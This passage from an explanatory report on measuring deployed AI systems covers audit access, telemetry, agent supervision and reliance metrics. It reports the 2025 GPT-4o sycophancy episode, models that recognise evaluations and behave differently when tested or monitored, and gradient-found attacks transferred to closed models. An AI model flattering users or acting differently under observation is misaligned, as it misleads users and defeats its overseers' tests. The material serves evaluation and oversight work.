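The firm's best option is to delete whole clauses first. If the file has 200 clauses, deleting each one in turn and running each version 20 times would cost about $2,000. The engineer could then delete single sentences from the few clauses whose removal changed the output. Like any deletion test, this could miss a right that the contract states twice.

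### Different answers to the same prompt

Many APIs let customers reduce the randomness in a model's output by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, so testers can't use this setting to make their tests repeatable.

Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to an open-weight Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. Servers process requests in groups, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Group size can affect the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, and the rest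 of the answer then diverges. When the researchers rewrote the software so that group size made no difference, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. Customers of a closed model can't change the server software themselves.

This variation can make a change to the prompt seem to have an effect when it has none. Suppose the tool answers "yes" to a clause in 90 percent of runs. Two runs of the same prompt will then disagree 18 percent of the time, so an engineer who deletes a word and reruns the clause once will often see the answer change even if the word made no difference. Deletion tests therefore need repeated runs of both versions, as hint tests do.

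### Changes behind an unchanged name

Repeating a measurement also assumes that the model hasn't changed. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, while GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent. Customers could request either version by date, but OpenAI moved those who used the plain name "gpt-4" to the new one.

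The numbers do not show that GPT-4 became less capable. The code score fell largely because the June version put its code inside formatting marks that the test did not remove. An early draft of the paper tested only prime numbers and reported that accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the model had mostly switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "composite". But a change in behavior can matter to a customer even if ability has not changed. If the contract tool began its answers with "It depends" instead of "Yes", software that reads only the first word would fail on every clause.

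OpenAI still offers the model name "chat-latest", which points to a recent ChatGPT model. It changed the model behind that name in June, August and October 2026. The company tells customers about these updates and recommends its named models for regular business use.

Named models can also change while keeping the same name. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how both models processed images, announced the fix, and advised affected customers to rerun their evaluations. If the law firm had tested GPT-6 Sol on scanned leases on the 24th, its results would have been out of date the next day.

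OpenAI says a snapshot locks in one version of a model so that its behavior remains consistent. For GPT-6 Astra, the only snapshot available in October 2026 had the same undated name as the model. Customers therefore have to trust OpenAI to use a new name for any change that matters.

The firm can check for changes by asking the same questions about a fixed set of clauses every week and saving the answers. Suppose the tool returned "yes" for a borderline clause in 90 of 100 runs in September but in only 70 of 100 in October. That 20-point difference is about 3.5 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The test would not show whether the model, its filters or the server software had changed, or which month's answers were better.

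### Whether the host runs the model it names

Many companies rent out access to open-weight models, and a host can save money by running a compressed copy that stores each weight less precisely. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way for customers to detect this. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers from each. Software then measures the similarity, *k*, of pairs of answers by how often they match position by position:

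difference = average k(two host answers) + average k(two trusted answers) − 2 × average k(one of each)

If the host runs the right model, its answers should be about as similar to trusted answers as trusted answers are to each other. The software checks whether the gap between these two similarities is larger than chance alone would produce. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a range of alterations with a median success rate of 77.4 percent. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

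If a host's outputs differ from those expected of the model it advertises, the host may have cheated, but a software fault or an undisclosed setting could also be the cause. Either way, a score for "Llama" from one host might not apply to another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text often miss subtle changes, such as light compression or the use of a cheaper model for only some requests. Log-probabilities provide stronger evidence, but many services don't return them.

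Customers can't test a closed model against a trusted copy, because they don't have one. They can compare GPT-6 Astra's current answers with ones they saved earlier, or compare the answers from two companies that sell access to it, but they can't verify that either company serves the model OpenAI tested before release.

### The argument that black-box audits are not enough

An audit is a structured check of whether a system meets certain standards. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, which lets an auditor only send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access to the weights and internal activity. They add "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, code and the results of internal tests. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

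1. An audit should find a system's failures, including rare ones, and explain its decisions. Planned regulation relies on audits to do both.
2. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone can test. With queries alone, an auditor can prove that a failure exists by finding one, but can't prove that none exists.
3. The results depend on which inputs the auditor tries. A developer who knows the test can correct those outputs without fixing the underlying fault.
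4. Black-box access hides the system's parts, so the auditor can't test the model separately from the filters around it.
5. Explanations based only on inputs and outputs often fail to identify causes, and the reasons that models write for their decisions tend to be unfaithful.
6. White-box access allows stronger tests. Auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, look for particular knowledge in its internal activity, or train it a little further to see whether harmful abilities resurface.
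7. Outside-the-box information helps auditors choose better tests and trace a fault to the data or decision that caused it.
8. Developers can give auditors this access without a large increase in the risk of leaks.

Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny, and that auditors should always state what access they had. They also warn that a weak audit can do harm by making people trust a system without good reason. Three of the paper's 21 authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and so has an interest in better access.

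The second and third premises are hard to dispute. The sixth is strongest when applied to the search for failures. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to find damaging prompts on an open-weight model, then trying the same prompts on the closed ones. This supports the claim that gradients are valuable, but it also shows that outsiders could get some of the benefit without the closed model's weights.

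The sixth premise is weaker on internal knowledge. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. But a model given the words "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent them somewhere, so the auditor would have to find out whether that representation affects the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found cases where a model represented a concept such as "Spanish" but changing the representation did not change the output. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large networks is an unsolved problem.

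### Replies to the argument

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that an informative audit needs. Black-box access works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and tests what the system actually does. The paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice is too strong, because an audit of one version is weak evidence about a version that replaces it next month. But the paper doesn't claim that black-box access is always enough, and it leaves open when auditors need more, so the two papers are closer than they first appear.

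Many useful measurements don't require access to the inside of the model. A law firm can test whether its lawyers read leases faster and more accurately with the tool, and whether answers given with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. For a buyer with one narrow task, these results may matter more than anything an auditor could find inside the model. They are much less useful for detecting rare failures. If the tool misreads one clause in 10,000, the firm probably won't see the mistake in a test of 500 clauses. A regulator responsible for millions of users has more reason to worry about such mistakes than the firm does.

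Better access also does not make a model any simpler. A firm that ran an open-weight model on its own computers could record all of its internal activity, keep the version fixed and read every chain of thought. That would solve most of the problems with summaries, silent changes and log-probabilities. But the firm would still have no reliable way to turn the activity into an explanation, because its engineers would face the same noisy tests of features that Chanin found. The fifth premise therefore supports white-box access only as far as white-box explanations are reliable.

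Developers also have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. A rival can train its own model on the outputs of a better one, a practice called distillation, and a full chain of thought would give the rival more to learn from. OpenAI lists its limits on the reuse of hidden reasoning among its safeguards against distillation, and Anthropic says summaries of the reasoning prevent misuse. Theft of a model's weights would be a greater loss, since the thief could remove the model's safety training and nobody could recall the copies.

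These reasons justify withholding the weights and full reasoning from the general public, but are less convincing when applied to a few auditors under contract. Casper and colleagues point out that developers already trust their employees with the same secrets, and that rivals regularly recruit those employees. They also note that deeper access could expose poor performance or careless risk management, which gives developers a less respectable motive for refusing it.

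### Supervised access and embedded evaluators

Most proposed remedies would let an outsider run white-box tests without getting a copy of the weights. In one version, the auditor sends a program to the developer's computers, which run it on the model and return only the results. In a related design, the auditor develops the test on a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs it on the real ones. Casper and colleagues caution that some results could allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights, so someone would have to settle disputes over which requests are safe. In their view, how to design a system that is secure, flexible and thorough enough for rigorous audits is still an unsolved problem.

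Developers already sell limited access of this kind by letting customers fine-tune a closed model through an API. Casper and colleagues cited OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 as an example. But OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can't use fine-tuning to look for hidden abilities in that model.

Auditors could work at the developer's offices, with direct access to the model on secure computers. Casper and colleagues compare this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. The legal terms could follow those of financial auditing, which uses confidentiality agreements to protect the company and conflict-of-interest rules to protect the public. An evaluator who depends on a developer for pay or continued access has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, regardless of the technical arrangements.

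In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that month that his company would do the same. On 29 September, both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a White House accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

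What embedded evaluators can measure will depend on their access. With the full chain of thought, they could run hint tests on the original text instead of a summary. With the weights, they could use gradients and test internal features. With the deployment records, they could check whether the model being sold is the one they examined. If they may only send prompts, they will learn little that a paying customer couldn't, even if they work on site. Their reports should therefore state what access they had, which tests they ran and whether the developer could change the text before publication.

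## Measuring a system while people are using it

Even an evaluator with full access to a model mostly tests it on questions chosen in advance. The law firm's lawyers will ask other questions, often in a hurry, about contracts that aren't in any test set. To measure the tool in use, the firm has to rely on records of how the lawyers use it. Most of these records are telemetry, the usage data that a deployed system collects automatically.

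*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, collects the problems people run into when they monitor AI systems in use. NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The report gives total attendance as over 250, but the figures it lists for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations (whether its infrastructure provides steady service), human factors, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale impacts on people.

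Human factors covers how people and the system interact, including whether the output is good and whether the system is transparent to its users. The report lists five gaps here. Researchers know too little about how people and AI systems influence each other over time, about what users intend and how they perceive the system, about how they behave when using it, and about who they are. Practitioners also make too little use of their telemetry. The report also lists one barrier, the effort of collecting and interpreting feedback. At the law firm, a question about whether a tenant can leave early may come from a lawyer acting for the tenant, a lawyer acting for the landlord, or a trainee doing an exercise. A good answer would be different for each, but the question in the log would be the same.

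Rao and colleagues suspect that human factors is underexplored, because it had a wider range of problems than the other categories and made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. This evidence is modest because NIST chose whom to invite to two of the workshops and found many of the papers by following citations. Inviting other people or starting from other papers might have produced different shares.

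### From a click to a reported number

Suppose a lawyer clicks the thumbs-down button under an answer about a lease. The software stores the time, her account, the answer and perhaps the version of the model. At the end of the month, an analyst finds that the tool gave 20,000 answers and that lawyers rated 400 of them, 320 up and 80 down. The analyst can correctly report either that lawyers liked 80 percent of the answers they rated or that they gave a thumbs-down to 0.4 percent of all answers. If one trainee cast 60 of the 80 thumbs-down, counting people instead of clicks would give yet another result.

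Before any counting, someone has to decide what each click means. Every common signal has more than one plausible reading:

| Signal | Usual reading | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | The answer was good | The answer agreed with what the lawyer already thought |
| Thumbs-down | The answer was bad | The answer was right but unwelcome, or took too long |
| Regenerated answer | The first answer failed | The lawyer wanted to see whether the tool would repeat itself |
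| Copied text | The answer was useful | She pasted it into an email asking a colleague if it was wrong |
| Few edits to a draft | The draft was good | Nobody checked it |
| Abandoned session | The lawyer gave up | She found what she needed in the first line |
| Pop-up survey | Lawyers' general opinion | The opinion of those who didn't close the window |

The firm could find out which reading is more common by sitting with ten lawyers for an afternoon and asking about each click. If seven in ten regenerations are checks for consistency, the regeneration rate is a poor measure of failure at this firm. The result might not hold elsewhere, and lawyers may click differently while someone is watching.

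Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons also limit what users can report. A lawyer can't use them to tell the firm that an answer was fine but that the tool shouldn't be handling a particular client's papers. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of feedback features in chatbot interfaces, calls for social and institutional structures, as well as technical ones, to address the concerns of people affected by language models. Attendees at NIST's workshops raised a related worry they called the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where data are easy to get. For example, button ratings are much easier to count than missed deadlines.

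### When most people do not answer

Non-response can distort a survey far more than chance does. Suppose 1,000 lawyers see a pop-up asking whether they are satisfied with the tool. In this invented case 800 of them are satisfied and 200 are not, but the unhappy ones are six times as likely to answer:

| | Lawyers | Response rate | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 800 | 2.5% | 20 |
| Dissatisfied | 200 | 15% | 30 |
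| All | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |

According to the survey, 60 percent of lawyers are dissatisfied, three times the true figure. The usual formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 46 to 74 percent, which excludes the true figure because the formula accounts only for chance, not for who chooses to answer. Asking 10,000 lawyers instead would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure, to about 56 to 64 percent. If the firm assumes nothing about the 950 lawyers who did not answer, the 50 answers show only that between 3 and 98 percent of all the lawyers are dissatisfied.

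A smaller survey with a high response rate would be much better. The firm could pick 100 lawyers at random and follow up by phone. If 90 answer and 18 of those are dissatisfied, the share among the 100 must lie between 18 and 28 percent, whatever the other ten think. Random sampling adds about 8 percentage points of uncertainty on either side. The calls would take several hours and annoy some of the lawyers.

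The firm also can't assume that complaints are always overrepresented. One workshop attendee told NIST that users would probably ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy people would respond. But *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, found that 86 percent of the ratings in a large sample were thumbs up. ChatGPT's users may have been more willing to rate good answers than bad ones, or most of the answers may have been good. It is impossible to tell which without the opinions of users who didn't click.

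### Having a model read the conversations

People who ignore surveys still write to the model, and developers have started to use other models to read what they write. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe an early system of this kind at Anthropic:

1. A model summarizes each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar summaries into clusters.
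3. The software discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations. A model then writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, and a further check removes any that still contain private information.
4. A model arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can go from "writing assistance" down to help with a dark comedy.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics. It assigned 94 percent to the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Its accuracy may be lower on real conversations, because their topics are probably less neat. An audit that used 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. Clio is also cheap, at $48.81 for an example run of 100,000 conversations.

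Clio can also reveal the mistakes of other classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues compared its clusters with the output of Anthropic's safety filters and found that the filters often flagged requests for help with résumés and with the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters. They acknowledge that Clio can't establish what a user intended or what happened after the conversation, and that it misses rare events because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Their published results also exclude business customers, so a similar analysis would not cover the law firm's clauses.

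Chatterji and colleagues also tried to measure satisfaction, which is harder to identify than a conversation's topic, in a sample of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to label each interaction Good, Bad or Unknown based on what the user wrote after receiving an answer. Good interactions were about three times as common as Bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by summer 2025. The ratio of Good to Bad was above seven for conversations in which users expressed themselves or chatted, 2.7 for technical help, and 1.7 for images and other media.

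To check the labels, the researchers had people label 149 conversations from a public collection and calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each labeled 70 percent of conversations Good and the rest Bad at random, they would agree 58 percent of the time. If they agreed 64 percent of the time instead, kappa would be 0.06/0.42, or 0.14. GPT-5 had that same kappa when compared with the most common human label. The human raters agreed with each other only slightly more, with an average kappa of 0.20. By contrast, a classifier that decided whether a message was related to work had a kappa of 0.83.

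The human raters saw the user's messages but not ChatGPT's answers, because the answers were often long and could take an expert to judge. Even perfect agreement would therefore have shown only that GPT-5 judged the user's mood as people do. Chatterji and colleagues kept the measure, arguing that the low agreement mainly reflects how hard it is to infer satisfaction from text. That difficulty explains the disagreement but doesn't make the labels more accurate.

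They also compared the labels with about 60,000 answers that users had rated. After a thumbs-up, Good labels were about 9.5 times as common as Bad ones. After a thumbs-down, the two were equally common, so the classifier labeled many unhappy users as satisfied. Other unhappy users were labeled Unknown. About half of the interactions with that label had a thumbs-down, compared with 14 percent of all ratings. A ratio of Good to Bad leaves these users out, which probably makes users look happier than they are.

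The classifier misses many failures. A user who gives up on ChatGPT and closes the window writes no next message to judge. The sample also left out deleted conversations, business accounts, and people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. If a lawyer replies "Perfect, thanks" to a wrong answer about a notice period, an accurate classifier should still label the interaction Good, because she is satisfied. OpenAI published the prompts for the other classifiers but not for this one.

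### How people supervise agents

A single instruction to an agent can set off dozens of actions, so a rating of the final answer doesn't cover most of what happened. Developers can instead measure how closely people supervise the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) does this for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can turn on automatic approval for everything. They can also interrupt the agent during a turn, which is the work it does between the user's instruction and its next stop.

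| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. An analyst who saw only one row might conclude that people become careless (from the first) or more watchful (from the second). Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but people who complete 750 sessions may have been unusual from the start. To show that experience changes behavior, Anthropic would need to follow the same people over time.

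An interruption is also only weak evidence that the user caught a mistake. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing context or corrections in 32 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent, and the user had already received enough help in 7 percent. A rising interruption rate could therefore mean closer supervision, a slower product, or agents that finish the useful part of a task sooner.

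Approval rates are just as ambiguous. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Claude Code's users approve 93 percent of permission requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, or users may have stopped reading them. The programmer Simon Willison argued in August 2026 that confirmation fatigue is real, and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them behave safely.

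The log could help if it recorded how long each approval took. At 250 words a minute, a lawyer needs two minutes to read a 500-word letter to a landlord, so if she approves it after three seconds, she hasn't read it. Slow approvals are harder to interpret, since she may have been doing something else. The firm could measure more directly whether lawyers check requests by running a practice session in which the agent asks permission to do something clearly wrong, such as sending a notice to the wrong landlord, and counting how many lawyers approve it. This takes time to set up, and lawyers who know about the exercise will be more careful than usual.

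Developers know less about agents that their customers build. Anthropic examined almost a million actions by such agents and estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73 percent of them. But it could not link the actions into complete tasks, and a customer may have a reviewer whom Anthropic can't see. Anthropic also sampled actions rather than agents, so an agent that takes 1,000 small steps counts 1,000 times as much as one that takes a single step, and the percentage for a typical agent may be quite different.

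### When users rewarded flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

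User feedback was probably part of the cause. OpenAI trains its models to write responses that score well on a set of reward signals, and the update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment, and it had made several other changes at the same time, so the ratings may not be the only cause.

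Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users liked it in an A/B test, which compares people who receive the new version with people who keep the old one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive test results over the testers' impressions and released the model.

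The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The A/B test seems to have measured correctly that users liked the new version. The mistake was to treat their liking as a sign of quality, so a better test of the same kind would not have helped. The contract tool could go wrong in the same way if its provider trained it on lawyers' ratings, because a lawyer who hopes that her client can leave a lease early will like being told that the client can.

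### Right answers that come late or never

The firm would need less feedback if it could check each answer, but often nobody knows the right answer at the time. A break clause may not be tested until a tenant tries to use it in 2028, and most clauses never lead to a dispute. A paper reviewed by Rao and colleagues describes correct labels for systems in use as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

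The usual remedy is to have an expert review a sample. If a senior partner marks 200 randomly chosen answers and finds 95 percent of them right, the 95 percent confidence interval for the system's accuracy runs from about 92 to 98 percent. At ten minutes per answer, this takes her 33 hours. Detecting a decline takes longer. To have even a 50 percent chance of distinguishing a fall from 95 to 92 percent from random variation, she would have to mark about 500 answers before the change and another 500 after it, which would take more than 160 hours.

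The firm can get more from the partner's time by sampling suspicious answers more heavily. Suppose that 1,000 of the tool's 10,000 answers are suspicious, because they had a thumbs-down or low stated confidence. The partner marks 100 of these and finds 40 wrong, then marks 100 of the other 9,000 and finds 2 wrong. She has seen 42 mistakes in 200 answers, or 21 percent, but that is not the tool's error rate, because she deliberately looked where mistakes were likely. The correct estimate scales each group up to its real size:

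estimated errors = 1,000 × 0.40 + 9,000 × 0.02 = 580, or 5.8 percent

The estimate's standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for a simple random sample of 200. The partner also finds more mistakes that the firm can correct. She can't skip the 9,000 ordinary answers, because they will include confidently worded mistakes that nobody complained about.

### Users and tasks that change

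A score can also change because the mix of work changes, even if the tool does not. Suppose the tool reads 95 percent of leases correctly and 70 percent of shipping contracts. In January, leases make up 80 percent of the work and shipping contracts the rest, so the tool is right 90 percent of the time. By June the firm has won a shipping client, and leases make up only 40 percent. The tool is now right 80 percent of the time, although it is as accurate as before on each kind of contract.

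Chatterji and colleagues found that writing fell from 36 to 24 percent of ChatGPT messages between July 2024 and July 2025, while requests for information rose from 14 to 24 percent. Technical help, one of the lowest-rated topics, fell from 12 to about 5 percent. Messages that asked for information or advice, which got better ratings than requests to carry out a task, became more common. Some of the rise in the ratio of Good to Bad interactions may therefore have come from changes in what people asked for. But use of other media, the topic with the lowest ratio, also grew, so the net effect is unclear.

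The firm can correct for this kind of change by calculating June's accuracy with January's mix of contracts, which gives 90 percent again. The correction requires enough marked answers for every type of contract, and it can't account for changes nobody recorded, which often include the arrival of new users. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic's possible explanations include a doubling of users by mid-February and a shift from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work, but it couldn't separate these effects.

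In a field study, researchers follow the same people in their normal work, so new users can't distort the result. OpenAI describes a four-week randomized trial by the MIT Media Lab, in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT and reported on their loneliness, social life and dependence on the chatbot. Such studies are slow and expensive. One workshop attendee complained that approval can take months even for studies exempt from the full rules on human subjects, and by then the provider may have replaced the model, perhaps without changing its name. Participants can also refuse to work without AI, as they did in METR's second trial with developers.

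### Logs that outsiders cannot read

The provider has records of how millions of people use its model, the firm has records only of its own use, and a regulator may have neither. Rao and colleagues cite legal reasons for this unequal access. Logs may contain personal data that nobody can share without consent, and providers often promise business customers confidentiality. The firm's records are also incomplete if its lawyers ask a chatbot some of their questions from personal accounts.

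Providers can publish totals instead of conversations. OpenAI now releases aggregated, de-identified data on the use of its products in a quarterly series called Signals. Aggregation removes detail, especially about small groups. When Chatterji and colleagues linked messages to occupations, they suppressed every result based on fewer than 100 users. This left only one common work activity they could report for people in legal jobs, documenting and recording information. Privacy protection can also fail. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from *Clio*-style summaries.

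Users could also pool their reports. If lawyers at 50 firms noticed the same mistake with the same type of clause, each firm might dismiss it as a fluke, but a shared register would reveal the pattern. It could also pick up failures too rare for Clio or a sample of 200. However, Rao and colleagues found that existing databases of AI incidents use different criteria, and attendees said that incident monitoring depends heavily on what reaches the news. People also won't report a problem if reporting is a chore or they don't know they can. A register can therefore show that a fault exists, but not how common it is.

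### Models that recognize a test

Rao and colleagues also note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, and may therefore behave differently in ordinary use. This can happen without any plan to deceive. Test questions are usually tidy and complete, while a real request might be a lawyer's half-finished question with an email chain pasted below it, and a model may have learned to answer more carefully when a prompt looks like a test.

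One proposed check is to compare results from before release with those from live use. The firm could send 100 clauses with known answers through the tool twice, once in its usual test format and once inside an ordinary batch of work. If the tool gets 96 right in the test format and 88 in the batch, the test overstates how well it will do in practice. This experiment can't show whether the scores differ because the model recognized the test or because the batch was longer. The firm also has to keep the planted clauses out of its real files, where a lawyer might rely on one.

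The check could fail if a model also recognized the planted clauses, or if it behaved well whenever it detected any monitoring. Developers can look for signs of either problem in the full chain of thought, but the firm would have to rely on summaries, which may omit them.

### Measures under pressure

Attendees at the NIST workshops also brought up Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. Thumbs-up ratings may be a fair guide to quality as long as nobody acts on them. Suppose a provider is considering two changes to the contract tool. One corrects five wrong answers in every 100 and gets four more thumbs-up. The other corrects nothing but opens each answer with a compliment on the lawyer's question, and gets eight more. If the provider trains the tool only to get more thumbs-up, the training will favor the compliments,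 and the ratings will stop being a guide to quality.

The withdrawn GPT-4o update fits this description. Most of the remedies OpenAI promised would let it block a release based on other evidence. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over problems with the model's behavior even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These steps make releases slower, and expert testers will sometimes block an update that would have helped users. A test for sycophancy can also become a target if developers train models until they pass it.

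The firm can protect its measure by keeping the senior partner's marked clauses secret from the provider, so that the provider can't tune the tool to them. But then the provider also can't use them to find out what the tool gets wrong. The firm could give the provider half of the clauses and keep the other half for testing, but this would take twice as much marking.

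## How people use these measures to decide what to trust

The firm could have a confidence figure, a highlight, a paragraph of reasons and a grade for the developer's disclosures, all for the same tool. These help only if they lead the lawyers to accept more right answers or reject more wrong ones. Researchers test this by showing some people an AI system's answer alone and others the same answer with extra information, then comparing their decisions.

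### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews why people rely too much or too little on machines such as autopilots. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behavior, such as leaving the autopilot on or accepting the contract tool's answer. Researchers measure trust by asking people about it and reliance by watching what they do.

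Trust influences how much people rely on a tool but doesn't determine it. Lee and See point out that workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect what people do. A lawyer who distrusts an AI tool may still accept its answer because a letter has to go out that evening, while a colleague who trusts it reads every clause anyway because the client pays her to. Judging by a survey of their trust, the colleague would seem to rely on the tool more.

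Appropriate reliance means following a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Relying too much or too little can cause harm. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't notice that an automated navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators at some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

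Lee and See describe three ways trust can match or fail to match what a system can do. Calibration of trust is how closely a person's trust corresponds to the system's abilities, which is separate from the calibration of the model's own confidence. Resolution is how much trust changes when ability changes. If a tool reads 95 percent of leases and 70 percent of shipping contracts correctly, a lawyer who trusts it only slightly less on shipping contracts has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the tool in general. A lawyer who keeps last year's opinion of the tool after the provider changes the model has trust that is not specific to the current version.

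### Two rates that total agreement hides

The simplest measure of reliance is how often people's final answers agree with the system's. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates instead. To calculate them, researchers have each person answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates the definitions, which come to this:

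relative AI reliance = times people switched to the right answer / times they were wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times people kept their right answer / times they were right at first and the advice was wrong

Suppose two teams at the firm each read the same 100 yes-or-no clauses this way. In both teams the lawyers are right 74 times on their own, and the tool is right 80 times. No lawyer changes an answer that the tool agrees with. The invented results are:

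| First answer and advice | Clauses | Team A right at the end | Team B right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Lawyer wrong, tool right | 18 | 15 | 9 |
| Lawyer right, tool wrong | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 86 | 74 |

The lawyers on each team switched to the tool's answer 18 times in total, but 15 of Team A's switches were correct, compared with 9 of Team B's. With the same number of switches, both teams ended up agreeing with the tool on 88 clauses. They also have the same switch fraction, which is the share of disagreements in which people adopted the system's answer, here 18 of 30, or 60 percent. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports this measure alongside the two rates.

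Team A's relative AI reliance is 15/18, or 83 percent, and its relative self-reliance is 9/12, or 75 percent. Team B's rates are 50 and 25 percent. Team A got more clauses right than either the lawyers or the tool would have alone. Team B would have got as many right without the tool, and six more by always copying the tool's answer.

The rates leave out the eight clauses on which the lawyer and the tool were both wrong, although these mistakes are the hardest to catch because nothing signals a problem. Researchers don't agree on how to classify such cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, describes how three schemes treat someone who starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and still ends up right. One counts this as appropriate reliance, one has no category for it, and one calls it "beneficial under-reliance". According to the review, research on how valid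 these schemes are in different fields remains limited.

The rates are also based on few decisions, because only disagreements count. Team A's self-reliance is calculated from 12 clauses, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 47 to 91 percent. The firm can't calculate either rate from its ordinary logs, since its lawyers usually see the tool's answer before they form their own. It would have to ask them to answer first, which takes time and may make them more careful than usual.

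### Confidence figures

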